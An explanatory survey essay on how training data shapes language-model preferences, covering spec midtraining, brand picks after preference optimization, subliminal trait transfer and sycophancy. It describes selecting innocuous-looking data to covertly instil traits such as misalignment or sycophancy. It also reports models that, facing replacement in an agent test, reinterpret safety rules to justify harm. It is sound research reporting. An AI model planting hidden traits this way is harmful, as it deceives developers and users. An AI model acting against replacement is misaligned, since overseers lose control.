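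Training a model on some political opinions also shifts its other political opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on survey answers, mixing the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans in varying proportions. The models moved toward the group that supplied more of the answers, even on questions the training had not covered, though they moved less on those. Once one group supplied about 70% of the training answers, raising its share further made little difference on the new questions.

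### The same cheeses, two values

A developer who wants a model's likes to spread in a particular way could also tell the model why it has them. Li and colleagues do a version of this, which they call model spec midtraining. Before any fine-tuning on the behaviour itself, they train the model on many synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's written description of how the model should behave.

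For their demonstration, the researchers wrote two specs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Both contain the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributes them to a belief that good things should be affordable and easy to get, and the other to a fondness for American culture. The researchers midtrained a separate copy of the model on documents about each spec, then used general instruction data to teach each copy to chat and to identify itself as Llama. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese.

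The tests covered subjects absent from the cheese chats. When the researchers asked about items in fields such as art, literature, transport and fashion, the copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred the cheaper ones. When they asked for economic and cultural opinions, the copy trained on the pro-America documents took more pro-American positions. They repeated the training with four random seeds, so the result does not depend on a single run. Copies trained on the documents and the instruction data but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly.

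The cheese chats fit both values, as the first section noted, and Bayes' rule shows why the documents then matter so much:

odds after the chats = odds before × (probability of the chats under affordability ÷ probability of the chats under love of America)

If the chats are equally likely under both values, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If a copy's documents made affordability four times as likely as love of America, the odds would still be four to one after any number of cheese chats. The chats do rule out a model with no consistent tastes, so they strengthen whichever value the documents made more likely.

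The cheese answers do not rule out a taste for cheese alone, so the documents also have to make a broad value more likely than that narrow taste. They can do this because they describe Llama itself as holding the value. Strengthening the link they make between cream cheese and affordability would then raise the probability of all the cheese answers at once, just as answering as Hitler raised the probability of all 90 biographical answers.

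The documents contain more than explanations. In the pro-America set that Li and colleagues published, one document is a survey of Llama's cheese preferences and another is a review of a Californian Monterey Jack, written by Llama in the first person. A review like that comes close to demonstrating the behaviour, so the explanations may not account for the whole effect.

The same method could improve the sports experiment. One copy of Qwen could read that it supports Southern teams because it values tradition, and another that it does so because it likes warm weather. If only the first copy became more conservative after both learned the same 99 teams, the stated reason would explain the difference.

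### Six more attempts

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. It was an approximate repeat, since they did not have all of the original data and scoring code. They measured something stricter than whether a model ended up with the intended value. They wanted to know whether the documents had more effect on a model that also learned the cheese preferences:

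interaction = (documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose an untrained model takes the pro-American side 50% of the time, training on the cheese chats alone raises this to 52%, and training on the documents alone raises it to 65% (these figures are invented). If training on both gives 67%, the interaction is zero, because the documents still add 15 points and the cheese chats still add 2. If training on both gives 80%, the interaction is 13 points, and the documents have changed what the model learned from the cheese chats.

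The table gives the interaction for each model on a scale where 1 equals 100 points. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | +0.16\* |
| Gemma | +0.12\* | +0.04\* |
| OLMo | −0.01 | +0.09\* |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.20\* | +0.01 |
| Granite | +0.08\* | +0.06\* |

Seven of the 12 results are positive with an interval that excludes zero, though Gemma's interval for American culture barely does. None is clearly negative, so the effect is probably real. It is small, averaging about 0.05 for affordability and 0.06 for American culture, and hard to predict. Llama, the family in the original experiment, has the largest effect for American culture and none for affordability.

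Much of the change in values came directly from the documents. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the pro-America documents produced more pro-American answers without the cheese chats than with them. If the documents would have made a model pro-American anyway, its liking for cream cheese has not spread to politics.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile because Li and colleagues used four seeds on one model, while Baines and colleagues used one seed on each of six models. The intervals in the table therefore do not include the variation between training runs, and that variation might account for some of the unevenness.

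### When 2% of the examples disagree

The cheese chats are all consistent with both explanations. Real training data usually contains some contradictions, so Baines and colleagues designed a second experiment to test what effect a few of them have.

The setting is an invented shipping world where an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews. The clerk can follow a charter, choosing a crew by its qualifications and by rules such as priority for crews with fewer runs that year, or it can maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens. One copy was trained on documents about clerks devoted to the charter, a second on documents about clerks devoted to profit, and a third only on unrelated text.

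All three then learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the profit motive always lead to the same choice of crew. In two other versions, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the motives conflict and the clerk follows one of them. They tested the copies on new cases where the motives conflict, and the table shows how often each one chose the charter's crew.

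| Midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit documents | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The first column supports the cheese result in a larger model. Identical examples produced opposite behaviour depending on the documents. But 164 contrary examples reduced the charter copy's rule-following from 90% to 13%.

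Some of that drop was unrelated to the documents, because the copy with unrelated text also fell, from 37% to 5%. A fairer measure is the charter documents' lead over unrelated text, which shrank from 53 points with ambiguous examples to 8 points after the change. The 8-point lead understates the remaining effect, because rates near zero have little room to differ. In log-odds, the lead shrank from about 2.7 to 1.0, so over a third of the effect remained.

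The last column shows the effect of a few examples without any documents. With unrelated text, 164 examples that favour the charter raised rule-following by 40 points, from 37% to 77%. The 190 million tokens of midtraining had raised it by 53 points.

Only the 164 examples help distinguish the two motives, because the other 8,028 fit both. In the damaging case, all 164 favour profit. If each were only twice as likely under the profit motive as under the charter, ten would be enough to cancel odds of 1,000 to 1 in the charter's favour. By this reasoning, the model should shift toward the profit motive.

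Bayes' rule does not explain every result, however. In another version, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. By Bayes' rule, equal evidence on both sides should have left the documents' influence intact, but most of that influence disappeared. Neither motive alone fits all the examples, so the model may have learned a mixture of the two.

The effect was weaker in the opposite direction. After 2% of examples favouring the charter, the copy with profit documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (46% of cases against 38%), although Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal too. The profit motive might be harder to dislodge because choosing the cheapest crew is one simple rule, while the charter has seven that can decide a case. However, GLM-4.5-Air was the only model to resist the change this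 strongly.

Adding more documents gave little protection. Increasing midtraining from 190 million tokens to a billion raised rule-following after the contrary examples only from 13% to 17%. Model size did not help either, as the rate in Gemma 3 27B fell from 75% to 5%. The documents had no effect on the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, at any dose, even when all the examples were ambiguous. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but a drop this large appeared in several models.

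A conversation with the model would not have revealed the change. The charter copies that followed the rules in 90% and 13% of cases scored about the same on a quiz about the charter and were about equally likely to favour rules over profit when asked in general terms. Asking a model for its opinion of a brand could likewise miss a change if the model's recommendations no longer follow its stated opinion.

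### How much the reasons contribute

The best evidence that reasons themselves matter comes from another of Li and colleagues' experiments, which compared three specs. The first listed five bare rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third split them into detailed subrules. They trained two Qwen models on each spec and tested them as an email agent that learns it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. One common failure was reinterpreting the safety rules to justify the harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The second and third specs were equally long, so extra text alone does not account for the difference.

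In this setting, the documents also still helped somewhat when a few fine-tuning answers violated the spec. With no such answers, the model misbehaved in 6% of cases with the documents and 44% without them. When Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 with 2% of the answers replaced by ones that violate the spec, those rates rose to 31% and 65%. With 20% replaced, the model with the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as an ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5 that had neither kind of training.

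Other results suggest that models learn more from examples of behaviour than from explanations. About half of the charter documents work through a specific assignment. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions and trained Gemma 3 12B, rule-following rose from 22% to only 37%, compared with 65% for the usual mixture. They also left two of the seven charter rules out of the fine-tuning examples, so the model could learn them only from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules in 53% of cases, up from 19% with unrelated text, but followed the demonstrated rules almost perfectly. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, credits the chat examples with making the traits hold up in new situations.

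Later training can also weaken the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes midtraining a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose to behave well or badly, with their reasons for rejecting the alternative. After training in mathematical reasoning and coding, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour still answered differently on questions close to the documents, but were indistinguishable on tests of realistic tasks. This is a harder test than the cheese experiment because the later training included no examples of the behaviour for the documents to explain.

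The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that stated reasons direct the spread. When a model's training examples fit several values equally well, documents that explain the examples can shift the model toward one of those values. The effect varies in size between models, and some of it comes from demonstrations inside the documents. A few examples that favour another value can outweigh it.

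None of these experiments used a brand, but the shipping results suggest what could go wrong with one. Suppose a retailer trains its assistant on documents that say the assistant likes Tarnbrook coffee because it is cheap. The assistant might then favour other cheap products too, without changing its view of Tarnbrook's labour record. But if 2% of the sales chats used in training showed the assistant recommending an expensive Tarnbrook roast over a cheaper rival, it might learn to favour the name instead of the low price. It could still tell customers who asked that it likes Tarnbrook because the coffee is affordable.

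## Brand preferences learned from data that hardly mentions brands

In the cheese and shipping experiments, researchers trained a preference and checked whether it spread to other subjects. Conversely, training on ordinary requests unrelated to shopping can change which brand a model recommends, even though a search of the training data for the brand's name would find almost nothing.

### From naming a brand to picking one

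Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Three versions of the prompt told the model to name, choose or recommend a brand, such as a running shoe brand, and to reply with only the name. In a fourth version, the model first gave its recommendations freely and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

| Question | Categories, out of 42, where the models' most common brand changed | Answers matching the brand the model itself names |
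|---|---|---|
| Name one brand | – | 89% |
| Choose one brand | 6 | 73% |
| Recommend one brand | 16 | 57% |
| Recommend freely, then pick | 26 | 31% |

The models named Nike but picked Brooks, a running specialist. Their answers also changed from Chrome to Firefox, from Google to DuckDuckGo, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from Walmart to Aldi. Most of the brands they picked are smaller and have a specialist following, but they also picked Apple laptops and Hyatt hotels. Models from different companies showed similar shifts. For each of the 12 labs with at least three models in the study, the most common brand changed in 55% to 74% of categories.

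The change isn't necessarily a fault. A person might also name Nike but recommend Brooks, and Parikh didn't ask people the questions. The models named Visa as a credit card brand but picked Chase, possibly because Visa doesn't issue cards.

The models also don't avoid the market leader. The brand that a model names as the leader appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations. When it appeared, the model picked it 37% of the time, slightly more often than the 30% expected from a random draw. This helps reconcile the result with Monaco and colleagues' finding that famous brands appear in more answers. For example, Nike can appear in most lists of running shoes while Brooks gets most of the final picks.

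AI assistants were a special case, because labs' models favour their own lab's assistant. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other labs' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did, so the self-preference that Lehr and colleagues measured evidently doesn't extend to all of a lab's products.

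### The stage at which the pick moves

Most companies release only a finished model. Parikh used three open models whose developer also publishes the intermediate versions: Tulu 3 8B, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 7B, and OLMo 3.1 32B.

Pretraining had already linked some brands with recommendations. When Parikh gave Tulu's base model the start of a sentence recommending a good web browser, the model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the sentence was about a well-known browser, it continued with Chrome in 10.

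To compare the stages, Parikh showed each version a list of three brands, began its reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability it gave each brand. The three were the brand that the 102 models usually name, the one they usually pick, and a third. The table gives the probability of the picked brand relative to the named one, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ, with 90% intervals in the last column.

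| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference optimization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions but barely changed their brand choices. Preference optimization (DPO) shifted those choices in all three models, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed them little.

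The timing is less certain for OLMo 3 7B. When Parikh sampled its actual answers, using lists the model had written itself, it chose the picked brand 34% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 36% after DPO and 42% after reinforcement learning, so a user would have noticed the change mostly at the last stage. OLMo 3.1 32B's preferences also shifted during supervised fine-tuning when it had to recommend a brand without a list. All three models come from one lab and share much of their recipe, so they are not three independent tests.

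Parikh also had no copy of a model trained with DPO on different data for comparison. This matters because, according to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, fine-tuning on any data is likely to shift a model's stated favourites. Random drift is unlikely to move three models toward the brands that most other models pick, but some general effect of DPO might. Parikh checked one possibility, that DPO can concentrate probability on answers that were already likely. That would favour the base model's second choice, but the picked brand was the second choice in only two or three of the 26 categories.

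Other evidence suggests that later training affects attitudes to named entities. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models pairs of equivalent news stories, research papers or products, labelled with different outlets, journals or shops. Several models consistently favoured certain names. Preferences differed markedly between two models with the same Llama base, one trained by Meta as an assistant and the other by DeepSeek on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Still, models with strong preferences tended to rank the names similarly, which Khan and colleagues suggest could come from shared web text in their training data.

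### Pesto instead of ketchup

OLMo 3's DPO training data is public and contains 260,000 pairs of answers. Parikh searched it for requests that mention one of the 26 categories along with a word such as "recommend" or "best", then noted the first brand in each answer. The picked brand was the first brand named in three chosen answers and one rejected answer, and the market leader in five of each. So few examples could hardly have moved the pick by 24 points, though the search would miss indirect associations, such as an answer that praises privacy without mentioning DuckDuckGo.

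The same stage also changed choices that involve no brands. When asked to name a sauce, the 102 models usually say ketchup, but when asked to choose one, they usually pick pesto. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while the probability of ketchup fell from 72% after pretraining to 6% after DPO. In 23 such everyday categories, DPO moved all three models toward the answers that the other models choose.

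Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that decide which answers are better. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the chosen answer. In categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favours, Parikh found that DPO moved Tulu's pick toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14.

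This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Parikh tested the current GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that rated the answers. GPT-4o also presumably picks many of the same brands as the other 101 models, so anything that moved Tulu toward the most common picks would also have moved it toward GPT-4o's. A better test would use categories where GPT-4o's picks differ from those of most other models. OLMo 3 has no single judge, so Parikh used the brands picked by Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in half of the pairs. The two OLMo models moved by −4 and +3 points, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

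### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Data can carry a preference that it never states. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the procedure in four steps, shown here for owls:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it to love owls.
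2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains something else.
3. They fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the lists without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it answers "owl" more often than before.

The numbers contain the preference even though the student never sees the word "owl" in training. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make a given set of number lists most likely, using only the lists and the original model. The search found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

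The signal can get into the numbers because a system prompt about owls slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher writes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a case where making "owl" more likely also made "087" more likely, and a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the effect depends on which numbers the teacher prefers. They replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones, drawing each number as often as the teacher had started a list with it. In small Pythia models, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models they acquired only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their fit with the prompt must matter more in those models.

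Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. The mathematical reason they offered is that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small step toward the teacher's answers on any subject also tends to move the student toward the teacher's other behaviour.

Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between unrelated models, but it is far weaker. They trained many students and counted those that favoured the animal more than every control student did. When student and teacher shared a Pythia model, 97% passed this test, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points over a matched control. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference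 to the steering vector the student learns, because the parts of the vector that affect unrelated text, such as numbers, are largely specific to one model.

The effect is also fragile. The standard procedure worked in only one of the four models tested in *Subliminal Steering* (2026). Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the effect.

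### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general mechanism that also covers ordinary text. They start from an approximation to how a model assigns probabilities. If s is the system prompt, p the user's prompt and r the response, then

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) and ψ(p, r) are lists of about 10,000 numbers, one representing the system prompt and the other representing the user's prompt and the response together. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The effect of a system prompt, compared with having none, is then a single direction:

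v = φ(s) − φ(no system prompt)

For a preference pair with chosen response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, a score measures how far the pair points in that direction:

score = v · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

A positive score means the system prompt would strengthen the model's preference for the chosen answer. Researchers can calculate the score without knowing the hidden lists, by comparing the model's probabilities for the two answers with and without the system prompt.

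Suppose the lists have only two numbers and the prompt "You love Tarnbrook coffee" has the direction v = (1, 2). The training data contains three pairs, none of them about coffee:

| Subject of the pair | ψ for chosen minus ψ for rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet formula | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.1 |
| A bedtime story | (−0.7, 0.4) | 0.1 |
| A late train | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| Sum | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 |

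Each pair is almost at right angles to v, with a cosine between 0.06 and 0.14. The parts unrelated to Tarnbrook mostly cancel in the sum, which has a cosine of 0.95 with v. Training on all three pairs would therefore push the model toward favoring Tarnbrook, though no single pair would look suspicious.

Real scores vary much more. Suppose 100,000 pairs had an average score of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten of them would have an expected total of 0.1, which would be lost in random variation of about 3, but the whole set would total about 1,000, give or take 300. Someone who wanted the effect could get a much larger total from far less data by selecting the highest-scoring pairs. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top 5% would average about 2, so those 5,000 pairs would total about 10,000.

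Aden-Ali and colleagues select data in this way. In one experiment, they used a model told to answer in Spanish to score the pairs in a preference dataset that contained no Spanish. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs then answered in Spanish without being told to. The method also produced a preference for an animal and the persona of an evil ruler. The owl experiment fits the same account. Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes on the work that a teacher given the owl prompt tends to produce numbers that the prompt has made more likely, so the scores are positive on average.

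Unlike the owl numbers, the selected pairs also transfer traits well between model families. The account predicts this if different models represent the same prompt and response similarly, which is more plausible for meaningful text than for strings of digits. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for sycophancy or for misalignment. After DPO on these pairs, all five students showed more of the intended trait than after training on a random subset. Four of the students were unrelated to the selecting model. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* also reports a successful replication, in which a student learned to prefer owls from the top 5% of a large set of ordinary pairs.

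### Sycophancy from neutral answers

OLMo 3's training data made the model more sycophantic, although nobody had selected the data for a hidden trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answers correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

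The DPO data was the same set Parikh searched for brands. Only 11 of its pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and the model never gives up a correct answer in these. The chosen answers also don't agree with users more than the rejected ones do in general. A language model judged that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected answers endorsed the user's stance.

The difference between the models that wrote the answers mattered. In half of the pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic on the test. A copy of OLMo trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts and answers were identical, so the labels must have caused the difference.

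Blank and colleagues trained 15 such students with different pairs of teachers. A student's sycophancy tended to rise with the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates:

ln(chosen model's rate ÷ rejected model's rate)

This measure is 0 when the teachers are equally sycophantic, about 3.1 for the original Qwen pair, and −3.1 when the labels are swapped. It accounted for 76% of the variation between students. The measure is based on the reasoning that DPO rewards a student for whatever makes the chosen model's answers more likely than the rejected model's, including traits that neither answer displays. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase.

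The signal was spread thinly across the data. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy, and 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce all of it. Selecting pairs with Aden-Ali's score barely worked here either, since the top 25,000 made a student at most 3 points more sycophantic than a random 25,000 did. Blank and colleagues think this is because nearly every pair contrasts the same two teachers, which leaves few especially sycophantic pairs.

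### Which explanation fits the brands

The kind of subliminal learning that passes a preference for owls from one model to another through number sequences doesn't explain the brand result well. It works best when the teacher and student are copies of the same model, but GPT-4o judged the answers used to train Tulu, which is a Llama model, and Qwen models wrote many of the answers used to train OLMo. Both datasets also mix answers from many models, and such mixing mostly suppresses the effect in the number experiments.

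The closest test of a judge's influence also gives Parikh's suspicion only limited support. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge with a favourite animal score made-up words or numbers written by a student, which saw only the scores. The student's preference moved measurably toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small, changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by at most about 18%, and they rarely affected the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

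But their judges scored nonsense, while GPT-4o scored real answers to questions, so its scores could convey more of its preferences to an unrelated model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed a favourable attitude toward New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families.

The log-linear account fits better because it covers DPO on ordinary answers and works across model families. Its experiments select pairs for a particular effect. Nobody selected Tulu's or OLMo's data to favor Brooks, but a judge also selects when it decides which answer wins. If GPT-4o slightly prefers answers that sound like a knowledgeable enthusiast, pairs about history or programming could each push the student a little toward that voice. Pretraining has already connected that voice with Firefox and, presumably, with Brooks and pesto. The student would learn the enthusiast's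 way of giving advice and pick up the brand preferences with it, much as Graham and colleagues' models picked up a speaker's politics along with a taste in music. The enthusiast's manner could then be visible in the training answers even though they don't mention the brands.

The simpler explanation, that DPO teaches models to avoid the obvious answer, accounts for little of the change in brand preferences. Across all 42 categories, DPO tended to raise brands that were less obvious to the base model, but the correlations were only −0.14 to −0.23, which accounts for at most about 5% of the variation. In the 16 categories where the 102 models pick the market leader, DPO did not lower the leader's share, although a rule against obvious answers would have lowered it there too.

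The sycophancy result is the closest precedent because it involves the same OLMo data and the same stage of training, but it doesn't show that sycophancy causes the change in brands. In the official Tulu 3 models, sycophancy fell slightly at DPO while the brand pick moved by 11 points. Blank and colleagues' work suggests a better version of Parikh's test on OLMo. Parikh checked whether the students moved toward Qwen 3 32B's favourite brands, but if a student learns the difference between its teachers, its shift toward a brand should depend on how much more often the large Qwen model recommends that brand than the small one does. If both recommend Brooks equally often, the student may learn nothing about Brooks from their answers.

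The roles of the judge and the enthusiast's voice therefore remain conjectures. The model that Blank and colleagues trained with swapped labels could help. If it picks Nike more often than the version trained on the original labels, the contrast between the teachers is shaping its preference in running shoes. If both versions move toward Brooks, something about DPO itself is the likelier cause. To test the log-linear account, researchers could score Tulu's preference pairs against a prompt such as "Recommend what an enthusiast would choose" and predict the change before training. They would need to predict it in advance because, with enough system prompts to choose from, one will fit almost any change afterwards.

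## Why favour can turn into absurd superlatives

Plenty of sensible advisers would pick Brooks over Nike, but hardly anyone would call Musk fitter than LeBron James. A model that merely liked Musk could have praised his rockets and conceded the basketball. At least five things could turn a liking into a claim that its object is the best at nearly everything. With Tarnbrook as the example, they are:

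- A halo. The model adds a general bonus to Tarnbrook on every attribute, so its coffee, wages and delivery vans all seem better.
- A winning rule. The model has learned that Tarnbrook comes first in any comparison, whatever the comparison is about.
- An admirer's role. The model has learned to play someone loyal to Tarnbrook and answers as that person would.
- A one-sided reward. Training pays more for more praise and never penalises excess.
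- Pressure. The weights contain little favour for Tarnbrook, and the wording of the question or the search results produce the praise.

They can occur together. A one-sided reward, for instance, describes the training, and what the model learns from it could be a halo, a winning rule or a role. Still, they predict different answers to some questions:

| Explanation | Contest the entity should lose badly | Degrading contest | Request for criticism |
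|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | It wins only if the bonus exceeds the gap | It comes last | Criticism is milder |
| Winning rule | It wins | It wins | No change |
| Admirer's role | It wins, or the model changes the subject | The model objects or finds a compliment | The model defends it |
| One-sided reward | It wins, more extravagantly as training goes on | It wins if the reward counts that as praise | Praise creeps in |
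| Pressure | It wins if the wording or search results favour it | It wins if the user seems to want that | Criticism is as harsh as requested |

### A bonus in every comparison

A standard way to model contests gives each competitor a skill and turns the difference into a probability. If the model favours A, A also gets a bonus:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(skill gap + bonus)

The skill gap is A's skill minus B's. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes 95% and −3 becomes 5%. Chess ratings use a curve of the same shape, where a gap of 3 equals about 520 rating points.

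Suppose a developer trains a model only on close contests, where the gap is about 0, until it picks A 98% of the time. That takes a bonus of about 4. If the bonus carries over to a contest in which A trails by 3, the formula gives sigmoid(−3 + 4) = sigmoid(1), so A's chance of winning rises from 5% before training to 73%. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured from any model.

The same numbers show where a halo should stop working and a winning rule should not:

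| Skill gap | No bonus | Bonus of 4 | Winning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| −3 | 5% | 73% | 98% |
| −6 | 0.2% | 12% | 98% |
| −9 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 98% |

The close contests used in training fall in the top row. The last two columns are identical there, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the model learns.

More training would raise the bonus more and more slowly, because a model that already picks A 98% of the time has little left to correct. If training adjusted only the bonus, at a fixed learning rate, reaching 12 would take nearly 3,000 times as many steps as reaching 4. Before this training, the model would presumably put Musk's chance of being fitter than James far below 1%, so a halo learned from close contests alone would be unlikely to reverse that answer.

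The bonus also has to be specific to A, since a constant steering vector toward approval would raise B just as much. On an attribute that nobody wants, a halo should make A less likely to be chosen. With a bonus of −4, A would win an otherwise even contest only 2% of the time.

### The halo effect in people

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in work on ratings of military officers. The term usually refers to the way an overall evaluation of a person influences judgements of their individual attributes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that this covers two different claims. In the weak version, people who like someone assume good things about attributes they know little about. In the strong version, liking someone changes how people judge even the attributes they can see for themselves. Nisbett and Wilson think Thorndike believed the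 strong version.

In one experiment, 118 students each watched one of two interviews with the same Belgian college instructor. He was warm and respectful towards his students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale, and the averages were 5.48 for the warm interview and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of those who saw the warm interview liked his accent, while the great majority of those who saw the cold one found it irritating.

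Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students to check whether he had smiled more when he was being warm. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both interviews.

The students could not reliably explain their own ratings. Most denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold interview tended to reverse cause and effect, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. A chatbot's stated reason for preferring Musk deserves at least as much suspicion.

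A model that called Tarnbrook a good employer while knowing nothing about its wages would show a weak form of this effect. Ranking Musk above James for fitness would be a strong form, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about both men. That ranking also goes further than anything in the experiment, because whether an accent is appealing is a matter of taste, and no student had to contradict a plain fact.

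Halo is hard to measure because good qualities can really occur together. A well-run company may have both better coffee and better wages. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argued that the usual measures failed to separate this true halo from illusory halo, and proposed a moratorium on using them as outcomes in applied research. An experiment avoids the problem by changing the overall impression while holding the attribute fixed.

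### Halos in language models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts this design for language models. A model rates one attribute of an asset on a seven-point scale, both with and without a good or bad description of an independent attribute. Any shift in the rating toward the added description counts as a halo effect.

Attractive faces have this effect on models that accept images. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) had three such models choose between opposite traits in 33 scenarios, and found a significant halo effect in 28 scenarios for one model, 32 for another and all 33 for the third. One of the models, Qwen2, chose "trustworthy" over "untrustworthy" at an average rate of 0.78 for the more attractive faces and 0.64 for the others. For "confident" over "insecure", the rates were 0.69 and 0.40.

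In the formula, those gaps correspond to bonuses of about 0.7 and 1.2. A bonus of 1.2 can decide a close contest, but if the entity trails by 3, it raises the chance of winning only from 5% to 14%.

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 models judged literary style. All 13 models favoured text labelled as human-written more strongly than the people did, with effect sizes (Cohen's h) between 0.40 and 1.50, compared with 0.28 for people. Centred on 50%, an effect of 0.40 is roughly the difference between choosing something 40% and 60% of the time, and 1.50 is roughly the difference between 16% and 84%. The highest value came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an outlier, and the other 12 models averaged 0.67. Labels can presumably influence judgements of style more because style has no right answer.

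Models that grade essays also show a halo, though apparently no more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score Portuguese and English essays and measured how much an essay's separate scores moved together beyond what its quality explained. On the same scoring system, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli's first comparison had suggested that the models matched or exceeded trained human raters, but it used different essay sets and scoring systems. Requesting each score separately halved the halo, so part of it came from scoring everything at once.

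These halos come from ordinary training, plus a face, a label or an essay in the prompt. Nobody trained the models to favour a particular name, so the studies don't show how large a halo deliberate training could produce. They make a halo effect a plausible mechanism for Grok's more extreme verdicts, but the effects they measured are mostly too small to explain them.

### Directions for good and bad

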